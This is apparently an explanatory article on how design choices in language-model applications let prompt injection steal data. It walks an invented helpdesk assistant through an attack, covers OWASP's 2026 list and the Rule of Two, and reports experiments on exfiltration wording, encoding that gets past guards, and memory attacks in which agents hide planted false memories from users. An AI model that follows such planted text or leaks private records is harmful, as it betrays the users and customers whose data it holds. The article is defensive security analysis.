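# Design errors in language-model applications that let prompt injection steal data

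## How prompt injection turns a design error into stolen data

Prompt injection is text that a language model follows as an instruction even though it came from someone with no right to instruct it. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text in reply to text, and companies now build them into software that answers customers, sorts email and searches internal files. An attacker who can get a few sentences into the text the model reads may be able to steer it. The harm can range from a rude reply to the theft of a customer database, depending mostly on what the developers have connected to the model.

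Most of these applications have the same parts. The developer writes a system prompt, standing instructions that set the model's role and rules and that users do not normally see. The user sends a message. The application then often searches a document store and adds the best matches to the model's input, a step called retrieval. It may also offer the model tools, which are functions such as a database lookup or a web request. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary code carries it out and returns the result. The application then displays or emails the model's answer. Most applications also keep a trace, a record of the prompt, the retrieved text, the tool calls and their results, and the answer, which engineers use to investigate problems.

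### One sequence of text

A model's context contains the system prompt, user message, retrieved documents and tool results, all "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (words and pieces of words), as the software developer Simon Willison puts it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Developers usually put markers between the parts, and model makers train their models to give the system prompt more weight. Both measures help, but text anywhere in the sequence can still influence what the model does. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to applications mixing developers' instructions with third-party data in one natural-language context, with no reliable way to keep the two separate.

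Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a careless program passes it to the database to run. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's value separately so that the database never treats the value as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software-security firm, that language models have no equivalent, so each defence makes a successful attack less likely but not impossible. Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known list of risks in these applications, said in the same article that three years earlier people expected prompt injection to be like SQL injection and largely preventable with enough care, an assumption he now considers false.

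In direct injection, the attacker types into the application as its user. In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives inside a document, email, web page or tool result, and the person using the application may have done nothing wrong. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something that embarrasses its vendor. He finds that developers who confuse the two often dismiss the whole subject, because they don't see a chatbot giving out a napalm recipe as their problem.

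### The helpdesk assistant

In an invented but ordinary example, a software company has 1,000 customer organisations, its tenants, and runs one assistant that handles support tickets for all of them. The tenants share a search index of 2 million text passages, an average of 2,000 per tenant, cut from manuals, contracts and old tickets. When a ticket comes in, the application adds its text to the model's context, searches the index for relevant passages, looks up the sender's account in the customer database and emails a reply.

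Its developers made four choices in the first design, and had a reason for each:

- They put the key to the customer database in the system prompt, so that the model could include it in lookup requests. This gave them a working prototype quickly.
- They let each search rank all 2 million passages and had code discard other tenants' results afterwards. One index is simpler to run than a thousand.
- They gave the model a general web-request tool that fetches any address, because some answers depend on a public status page or an online manual.
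- They sent full traces to an outside logging vendor, so that engineers could replay a run when a customer complained.

Prompt injection through a support ticket is neither clearly direct nor clearly indirect. The ticket's author may ask about their own account, and the assistant should act on that request. But the author has no right to direct what the assistant does with anyone else's data, and both kinds of request can appear in the same paragraph of plain English.

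### Plant, read, gather, send

The attacker plants the injected text by opening a ticket, which anyone who knows the support address can do. The ticket contains a believable complaint and a passage written to look like guidance from the support team. A person skimming the queue might notice the passage, but attackers can also hide text. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which invisible Unicode characters in shared documents helped extract a two-factor login code for Slack.

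**Read.** The application adds the ticket to the context, where the planted passage has the same form as the developer's instructions. The model may well ignore the passage, and measured success rates vary widely with the model, the attack and the defence. But the attacker can easily send another ticket. Willison distrusts "guardrail" products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. If one attempt in twenty gets through and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes fourteen has a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that ignores one wording will tend to ignore close copies, so the attacker has to vary the wording.

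**Gather.** The database key is already in the context. The model can look up any account's records, because the key gives access to all of them. The index returns other tenants' passages before code discards them, so a single mistake in that code would put those passages in the context as well.

The model sends the stolen data by asking the web-request tool to fetch an address on the attacker's server, with the data written into the address. The server logs the address, so the attacker gets the data whatever page comes back. Removing the web tool would not fully prevent the theft, because the assistant emails its reply to whoever opened the ticket, who in this case is the attacker. The logging vendor also receives the key and the records as part of the trace, whether or not the theft succeeds.

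In June 2025, Willison described the same danger as a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content makes the first two steps possible, access to private data allows the third, and external communication allows the fourth. Loading an image from a web address counts as external communication because it can carry data out, and so does a link that the user clicks. A later guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, turns the same idea into a limit on designs.

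The cases Willison lists suggest that this pattern recurs. They run from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and GitLab's Duo chatbot in the weeks before his post. In the GitHub case, a single server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, supplied all three capabilities. It could read public issues, which anyone may file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests that carried private data out. The cases come from researchers' reports, which show that data could be stolen this way from each product but not how often criminals did so.

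Willison also notes that vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. The models could still be fooled after the fix, but the fourth step failed, so the theft did too. This protects people who use a vendor's product as shipped, but not those who connect tools from different sources themselves, since no vendor oversees the combination.

### Design errors and ordinary bugs

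A design error is an architectural choice that works in normal use but leaves a way to steal data once an attacker fools the model. The helpdesk's web-request tool fetches the address it receives, as its specification requires. The database accepts a valid key, the logging vendor stores what the company sends, and every test with harmless tickets passes. An ordinary bug, by contrast, makes code do something its author didn't intend. If the helpdesk's filter compared the ticket's tenant number with the wrong column, other customers' documents would appear in replies during normal use, a test would catch the bug, and a short patch would fix it.

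A reviewer can find design errors without predicting any particular attack. The reviewer assumes that the model does exactly what an attacker wants with the text and tools the application gives it, then lists everything that could reach an outsider. For the helpdesk's first design, the list includes the database key and every account record. Removing the key from the system prompt shortens the list however the model behaves, whereas a better model only makes it less likely that an attacker will obtain what is on it.

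Bugs and design errors can also make each other worse. The wrong-column mistake does so much harm only because the search ranks every tenant's passages. Design errors are harder to give up than bugs because they have benefits, such as a faster prototype, a cheaper index, or an assistant that can look things up on the web. Willison points out that access to private data is one of the most common reasons to give a model tools.

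### The OWASP list and its premise

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for language-model applications, notes that OWASP's documents have no legal force but that auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline. On August 3, 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications ("LLM" stands for large language model).

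Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' votes. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Wilson told ReversingLabs that classifiers picked out the 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The votes received 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads chose this split because the list is a consensus product and they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgment. The incidents could still move an entry when they differed sharply from the votes.

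Six of the ten categories bear directly on the helpdesk theft. The ranks below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Category | Where it appears in the helpdesk's first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | The planted passage in the ticket |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Customer records in web requests, replies and the vendor's traces |
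| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | A tool that fetches any address; a key that opens every account |
| 8 | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Hidden context exposure | The database key in the system prompt |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | One search across all tenants' passages |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A reply whose linked image a mail program loads by itself |

Two of the entries are broader than their names suggest. The hidden context entry covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text as well as the system prompt. SC Media reports that OWASP advises assuming outsiders can discover all of it and keeping credentials elsewhere. The sensitive information disclosure entry, as Respan summarizes it, covers leaks through tool-call arguments, logs and telemetry as well as the displayed answer, so it applies to the helpdesk's logging arrangement.

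DCOD describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the categories in three rings. The outer ring contains entry points, including prompt injection. The middle ring contains amplifiers, including excessive agency and hidden context exposure, and the centre contains harms, including data theft. Most of the choices the helpdesk's developers made involved the amplifiers.

The project leads tell developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attacker succeeds. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Wilson's own recommendations: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin adds that Wilson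 is also an executive at the security company Exabeam and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts the premise but worries about how people will apply it. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it emerges anew on each run, and that adding more gates will not make the agent secure. He thinks detecting and correcting failures quickly would do more. This is a fair warning about trying to judge every action an agent might take, but it applies less to limits on data. A company cannot foresee what the helpdesk assistant will write, but it can restrict the assistant's lookups to the ticket sender's account, and that limit holds on every run. Detection also comes late for theft, because a company can replace a stolen database key but cannot take it back.

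OWASP's list covers the model as a component inside an application. For models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions, OWASP refers readers to a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Both lists apply to the helpdesk assistant, which answers questions but also runs lookups and sends email.

### What the incident counts leave out

Ranked by incident counts alone, prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would also be low if few attackers had tried or if many had succeeded undetected. Invicti reads the low count as a sign that the defences are working,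 which the data do not establish.

Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many applications were exposed and how many attempts each one faced, and a database of reported incidents has neither figure. Its sources also miss some incidents. Public vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products, whereas the helpdesk assistant is one company's private system. A theft through the assistant would look like a ticket, a lookup and a web request, so the company might never learn that there was anything to report. Classification could also affect the counts, because someone who sorts incidents by their result would file an injection that leaked records under sensitive information disclosure.

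People already plant instructions on public web pages, though mostly for purposes other than theft. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of one monthly crawl of the public web, for 3,963 typical phrases and then checked the matches. With two further sources, they confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, some of them aimed at customer-support agents. Within the crawl, they found planted instructions on roughly eight pages per million. Site operators had placed about 80% of these, often to disrupt or detect automated visitors. Only 220 came from ordinary users' posts and comments, the nearest equivalent to a hostile ticket. The search would have missed instructions with unusual wording, and the crawl did not cover support queues or inboxes.

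## Mapping where data enters, mixes and leaves

A reviewer who assumes that an attacker controls the model needs to know what the model can read and whom it can reach. A design review therefore starts with a map of the application, made of three lists and the connections between them.

1. List every source of text that reaches the model, and note beside each one who can write to it. A source is untrusted if anyone outside the organisation, or outside the user's authority, could have written or changed any part of it.
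2. List every private store the model can read, going by what its credentials allow. The helpdesk assistant needs one customer's account to answer a ticket, but its key opens the accounts of all 1,000 tenants.
3. List every outbound channel, meaning any route by which data can reach an outsider, whether or not anyone built it for sending.
4. Connect every untrusted source to every store, and every store to every channel. Each combination is a path. Strike out a path only if ordinary code blocks it; an instruction in the system prompt doesn't count.

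Reviewing each component separately would miss most of these paths. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and describes attacks on agents in which each action is authorised but the combination causes harm.

The list of channels through which data can leave tends to have gaps, because some channels don't look like ways to send data. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes an example from August 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user before running most commands, but not before running some that look up a server's network address. A lookup passes the server's name to whoever runs that domain, so any data written into the name reaches them too. Connectors, which are ready-made links between an assistant and an outside service such as Slack, can also hide a channel. PromptArmor, a company that sells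 monitoring of third-party AI products, found connectors that pass the user's input to another AI service, which the customer may never have reviewed.

For the helpdesk assistant's first design, the three lists have twelve entries.

| List | Entry | Who can write to it, what it holds, or who receives from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tickets | Anyone who knows the support address can write one |
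| Source | Attachments | The same people, with more room to hide text |
| Source | Web pages | Whoever runs the site, and anyone who can post on it |
| Store | Account records | Every tenant's customers |
| Store | Other tickets | Every tenant's past complaints and the replies |
| Store | Internal documents | Manuals and contracts |
| Store | Database key | Access to all the account records |
| Channel | Reply email | The person who opened the ticket |
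| Channel | Web-request tool | The owner of any server the model names |
| Channel | Links and images in the displayed answer | The owner of the server that the link or image points to |
| Channel | Ticket notes that customers can see | Anyone with access to that ticket |
| Channel | Logging vendor | The vendor's staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems |

### Counting the paths

Three sources, four stores and five channels make 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 paths. If the developers replace the web-request tool with ordinary code that fetches the status page and the manuals from fixed addresses, web pages are still a source, but there is one fewer channel, which leaves 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 paths. Then taking the database key out of the context removes a store and leaves 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

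The drop from 60 paths to 36 doesn't measure how much safer the assistant is, because the count depends on how finely the reviewer divides the lists. Splitting attachments into documents and images would raise the first total to 80 without changing the application. The count also gives every path the same weight, although sending the database key to an attacker's server could expose every customer, while copying a manual to the logging vendor might harm nobody. An attacker needs only one path. If the lookup code can still access every account after the key is removed from the context, an attacker can submit a ticket requesting another tenant's records and receive them in the reply email.

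A reviewer who knows there should be 60 paths will notice having considered only 20. The number of paths is the product of the lists' lengths, so it reaches zero only when one of the lists is empty, which is the reasoning behind Willison's lethal trifecta.

### Session taint

Programmers call data tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or is computed from such data. In ordinary software, they can often trace tainted data from one variable to the next. But a language model's output can depend on any part of its context, so nobody can reliably identify which words an injected passage influenced. The cautious rule is to treat everything the model produces after untrusted text enters its context as tainted, including search queries, tool requests, notes and replies.

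The helpdesk assistant reads the ticket first, so its sessions have no clean phase. Looking up the account before opening the ticket would help only a little. The attacker could not influence that lookup, but the records would already be in the context when the hostile text arrived, and the model could still send them out. Reading trustworthy text afterwards doesn't remove the taint, and the model's summary of a tainted ticket is also tainted.

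This rule is deliberately pessimistic, since most tickets contain no attack and the assistant will usually handle them as its developers intended. Taint identifies the actions that need a control outside the model, and in the helpdesk every action needs one.

Taint can also outlast a session in anything the agent saves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* on personal agents, assistants that keep notes about their user and load them in later sessions. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves a false memory, reveals nothing about it in its visible reply, and then acts on it in a new session. On 56 test cases held out from training the attack generator, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against the OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's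 Claude Code toolkit running Sonnet 4.6.

The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) points out that the tests begin with the email already in an inbox that the agent reads, so those figures don't measure whether a spam filter would have stopped it. The attack also generally succeeded less often when a user was present to see the reply than when the agent ran on a schedule in the background. Even so, the experiment fills a gap that Chu had found a few months earlier, when none of the surveyed benchmarks tested attacks that build up across sessions.

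Old tickets serve as the helpdesk assistant's memory, even though it has no memory file. They include its replies and notes, and the search index contains passages from them. A hostile passage in one customer's ticket could appear in search results weeks later, while the assistant is answering somebody else. Tickets therefore belong on the map twice, as a source and as a store.

### The Rule of Two as a pass mark

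A map lists the paths but doesn't say when a design is good enough. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, 2025, offers a threshold. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

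"Changing state" covers actions such as deleting a file or editing a record. An agent that needs all three properties without starting a fresh context should not run autonomously. At a minimum, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

The helpdesk assistant has all three and fails, and it fails with 36 paths just as it does with 60. The rule leaves its developers three ways to pass:

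- Giving up A would mean accepting text only from trusted senders, which defeats the purpose of a support address.
- Giving up B would limit the assistant to public information, so it could explain a feature but not a customer's bill.
- Giving up C would mean that a member of staff approves each reply before it goes out, and that the other channels close too.

An agent can also move between configurations during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This order accounts for taint because the agent can't send anything after reading both web content and private data.

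Willison liked the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, whereas property C also covers damage. But he soon objected in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input combined with the power to change state. An agent with that pair can do harm without seeing any private data, and Willison noted that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

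Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data. On that reading, an agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but much of the judgment now depends on what counts as "sensitive". If the helpdesk assistant lost its database access but kept its email account, it could still send convincing phishing messages from the company's address. A reviewer who thinks of B as "private data" would pass that design, while one who follows Ayzenberg would count the mail system as sensitive and fail it. The narrower reading is less harmful if data theft is the only concern, because an attacker can steal little from an agent with no access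 to private data.

Two other weaknesses matter more for the helpdesk. The rule accepts human approval as a substitute for dropping a property, and people approve things carelessly. Meta itself mentions users who blindly confirm warnings. The AI Marketing Collective's *Claude Code stops asking about most commands on Friday* (2026) reports a study, commissioned by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. An automatic classifier blocked it 89% of the time. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default, and paid testers may care less than staff looking after their own customers. Still, 13.6% is low enough that a reviewer shouldn't accept "a person checks it" without asking how many items that person checks in a day.

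The other weakness is that the rule applies to one session at a time. In one session, an agent with no access to private data might read a stranger's email and save a note. In the next, it reads no email but loads the note, opens the accounts and sends a message. Each session appears to have only two properties, but together they complete the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested. Applying the rule properly means treating the agent's own memory as untrusted input whenever a tainted session could have written to it.

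### Wrong and outdated entries

The most common misleading label on a data map is "internal". It usually describes where a company keeps data, but the reviewer needs to know who wrote it. The helpdesk's internal documents include contracts with clauses that a customer's lawyers may have drafted. Its account records may include a company name that the customer typed into a sign-up form.

Calendars have the same problem, because anyone can send an invitation. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity demonstrated a malicious invitation that took over a PC through Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the takeover took about five seconds and that Perplexity has since fixed the flaw. The Zenity researchers also used a web page that scrolled rapidly through other addresses to plant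 false entries in users' browsing history, which few reviewers would expect a stranger to be able to write to. All the AI browsers they tested were susceptible.

A map can also be correct on the day of the review and wrong a month later. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors that were live in mid-May 2026 and found that 931 (37%) had changed by the end of June. The nine-minute figure counts every change, including many small ones, and PromptArmor sells change monitoring. But 21 connectors that could previously only read gained tools that create, edit or delete content, which would alter a map directly. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. A helpdesk team that had connected Dropbox just to read manuals would have acquired new outbound channels without changing its own code.

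Connectors can add sources too. During the same weeks, 283 of them began placing their own instructions in the model's context. The connector for a product called Aleph added both a source and a channel by telling agents to submit feedback whenever a tool gave bad results. PromptArmor notes that the feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work.

Larger vendors make the same kind of change. According to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026), Microsoft announced in release notes dated December 1, 2026 that certain Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors, previously read-only, could now add, edit and remove material in the services they connect to. Users normally have to approve each change, unless they have chosen "Always allow" for that tool.

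Administrators can limit some of this drift. According to PromptArmor, ChatGPT's settings let an organisation block any action that a connector adds later, or allow only new actions that read data. Rewriting an existing tool's description adds no new action, and PromptArmor counted 1,127 rewritten descriptions. Because a description affects when the model uses a tool, the safest arrangement is to store the reviewed tool list with the application and have code reject anything that differs from it. Useful updates then have to wait for a reviewer.

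### Checking the map against July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents four pieces of research, published over about ten days in July 2026, as examples of one shared flaw. Two of them are the memory attack and the connector study, and the other two concern a browser extension and a poisoned model. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a summary in Russian, attributes the problem to assistants' access to personal data, memory and outside services rather than to mistakes by the models.

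Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's assistant work in the user's browser with accounts the user has already signed into. The security company Manifold Security found that any other extension able to run a script on claude.ai could forge a click and start one of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude for Chrome never checked whether a click came from a person. By default, the user had to approve the task before it read anything, but users who had turned on "Act without asking" got no prompt. Manifold reported the flaw in May, and Anthropic had not patched it as of July 14.

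The limit of nine tasks was a repair. Before May, another extension could give Claude any text. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the repair "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it". A reviewer mapping who can write to each source would ask who can start a task, provided they treat a click as an input. A reviewer who listed only documents and messages would have missed the flaw, because the attacker supplies no text. The Hacker News' account describes how an attacker could start the read but not how they could send the mail out, so the reviewer would still have had to look for an outbound channel.

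The memory attack would appear on a map that lists memory as both a store and a source, but a map of a single session would show only an email entering and nothing leaving. The connector study describes changes that could open a path, though it reports no break-in. A reviewer would find such paths by redrawing the map whenever a connector changes.

The map would miss a poisoned model. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, gave extra training to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that ten poisoned examples were enough to make it reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The summary's explanation doesn't fit this case, because the flaw is in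 the model and no untrusted text has to enter the session. A reviewer could list the model as a source that its publisher and everyone who has retrained it can write to, but it is more practical to record where the model came from and decide separately whether to trust its supplier. If the model counted as an untrusted source, every session would be tainted before it read anything, and taint would no longer distinguish one design from another.

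## Separating untrusted documents from private records

The helpdesk assistant's first design puts a stranger's ticket and a customer's account records in the same context. The quickest fix leaves both there and adds a safeguard, such as a system prompt instruction to keep the records confidential or a detector that scans each ticket for planted instructions. Neither removes any of the paths the records could take to an attacker. Attackers can still steal the records if they find wording that gets past the safeguard, and several experiments have measured how hard that is.

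### The framing gap

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested how well an instruction protects a secret. They had an agent summarise a web page while its context also contained a session token and a policy that forbade showing the token to the user or sending it to any server but one. The attacker controlled only the page. The agent took a single step, in which it could finish with a message or post data to a web address. The token was fake, and the posting tool only recorded the request, so nothing left the machine.

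Each trial used a matched pair of pages, one clean and one poisoned. An attack counted as a success only if the agent kept the token private after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the poisoned one. This prevented an attack from looking effective when the agent would have leaked the token anyway.

GPT-4o, a capable OpenAI model from 2024, appeared safe against ten overt kinds of attack, such as direct commands, text hidden in the page's code and fake policy notices. It leaked data in none of 200 trials, while the smaller GPT-4o mini leaked data in 10% and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in 19.5%.

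Rahman and Kim then reworded one of the ten attacks. The new pages were meant to cause the same leak but presented the token as a routine part of a web request, such as a checksum or a configuration value, or gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in all 20 trials for two of these versions, and in 40% of trials across all versions. Rewording also sharply raised the leak rate on four of the five other models. Different versions worked on different models. GPT-4o leaked the token every time it was presented as a configuration value, but GPT-4o mini never did.

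Small changes in wording affected success as much as the idea behind the attack. Five paraphrases of the checksum version succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time against GPT-4o, with an average of 52%. Because an attacker can try several and keep the best, the chance that at least one works is more useful than the average. That chance was 52% for one randomly chosen paraphrase, 82% for two and about 96% for three.

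The 96% applies to an attacker who already knows a mechanism that works. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 pages around new mechanisms, none worked in 130 trials. Changing only the name of the requested field in a working page was much easier, and one such change succeeded 60% of the time. The first working page is therefore hard to find, but anyone who obtains a copy can easily adapt it.

The confidentiality policy had little effect. Without it, GPT-4o still ignored every overt attack, and its leak rate on the reworded attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a smaller difference than between two identical runs of the experiment. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model leaked data because it followed a planted step that looked like part of the task, not because an attacker persuaded it to abandon a refusal.

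In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for an explanation of prompt injection in models' internal activity. Markers in a model's context label each part with a role, such as user message or tool output. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the role from a model's internal activity, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave a model a conversation in which every part carried the user's label. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85% on average, the same as with correct labels.

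Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. At the helpdesk, a ticket written in the tone of the support team's guidance may therefore get some of that guidance's authority, even if the developers correctly label it as customer text.

### Defences in the same laboratory

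Rahman and Kim also compared ways to fix this weakness. They tested the policies on GPT-4o and most of the other defences on Llama 3.1 8B in a different test program, so the rates are comparable only within each group.

| Defence | Model | Result on the reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Short policy against disclosure | GPT-4o | 31.9% leaked |
| Policy listing forbidden actions, "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0% leaked |
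| The same list without "in any form" | GPT-4o | 48.8% leaked |
| Separate detector, told what to look for | GPT-4o mini | Flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones |
| Policy and page in one channel | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% leaked |
| Page in its own input channel | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% leaked |
| SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist injection | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% leaked |
| Destination allow-list | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% leaked |
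| Planner/reader split | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% leaked |

The broad policy is easy to add and worked in all 120 trials, but it depended on one catch-all phrase. A developer can't tell in advance which phrase will work on a given model, or whether it will still work on the next version. Rahman and Kim point out that the detector's perfect score is an upper bound, because the detector's prompt described the same behaviour that the attacks used.

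SecAlign stopped the kind of attack it was trained on. On a standard "ignore previous instructions" test, the ordinary model complied 20 times out of 20 and the SecAlign version never did. SecAlign's training didn't carry over to guarding a token in an agent with tools. Each rate comes from a single run, so it is unclear whether SecAlign is really worse than no defence, but attacks against it still succeeded at a rate far above zero.

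Rahman and Kim also tried a guard that inspected outgoing requests for the token. When the attacker asked the model to encode the token first, leaks returned to 50% on GPT-4o. A guard that decoded the expected encodings brought leaks back to 0%, but a simple letter-substitution cipher, which they had not built the guard to decode, got through every time.

The allow-list blocks every request to an address that isn't on it, whatever data the request contains, so rewording or encoding the data doesn't help an attacker. It also blocks legitimate traffic to other addresses, and data may still leak through a permitted one. The planner/reader split uses two copies of the model. The planner makes the tool call without receiving the page, and the reader summarises the page without access to the token. For overt attacks on the split, *The Framing Gap* reports 0 leaks in 100 trials in one passage and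 one slip by the planner in 100 in another, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison.

The split kept 90% of the agent's usefulness, but only in the sense that nine of ten summaries of clean pages named the page's main subjects. The task was also easy to split, because the planner could decide what to do without knowing what the page contained.

These experiments have other limits. The agent took one step, so the experiments don't cover an agent that tries again after a refusal or sends a secret out in pieces. GPT-4o is old, and the open-weight models are small. The token had no legitimate reason to leave, whereas the helpdesk must sometimes send account records to the customers they belong to. Rahman and Kim also tried three of the reworded pages and one new one on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a made-up secret, and got 0 leaks in 48 trials, which is consistent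 with a true rate of up to 7.4%. They could not tell whether the protection came from a newer model, a filter, a stricter system prompt or something else. The leak rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a current product fails, but they show how unreliable a policy can be when it is the only protection.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier tests had mainly replayed fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used programs that try an attack against the defence, score the result and revise the wording, and they also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

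Some of the 12 defences dealt with jailbreaks, but those against prompt injection fared no better:

- Two methods that change the prompt, by marking off parts of the text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material, went from success rates as low as 1% to above 95%.
- A fine-tuned model related to SecAlign went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four detectors let more than 90% of attacks through, and the fourth let through 71%.
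- MELON, which runs the model a second time with a harmless task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs, let through 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. Automated search has improved since. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 61.4% across seven models, compared with 32.8% for an earlier adaptive method.

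These results are for determined attackers with a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, and they gave the automated attacks on detectors the detector's confidence score as feedback. Someone who opens support tickets gets much less feedback, but the helpdesk assistant emails a reply to every ticket, and an attacker can learn from those replies which wordings had an effect.

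### Injection rates for recent models

Model makers now train against prompt injection and have made large progress. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases when the attacker had ten attempts, and in 63% when the attacker had 100. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for 100 attempts would have been about 99%, so some attack scenarios probably failed no matter how often the attacker repeated them.

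In 2026 Gray Swan ran a different test that used only indirect injections. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from the July system card for Opus 5, and The Decoder reports the result for Fable 5.

| Model | At least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
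| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Opus 5's rate for a single attempt was 0.2%. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the same benchmark, and it has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

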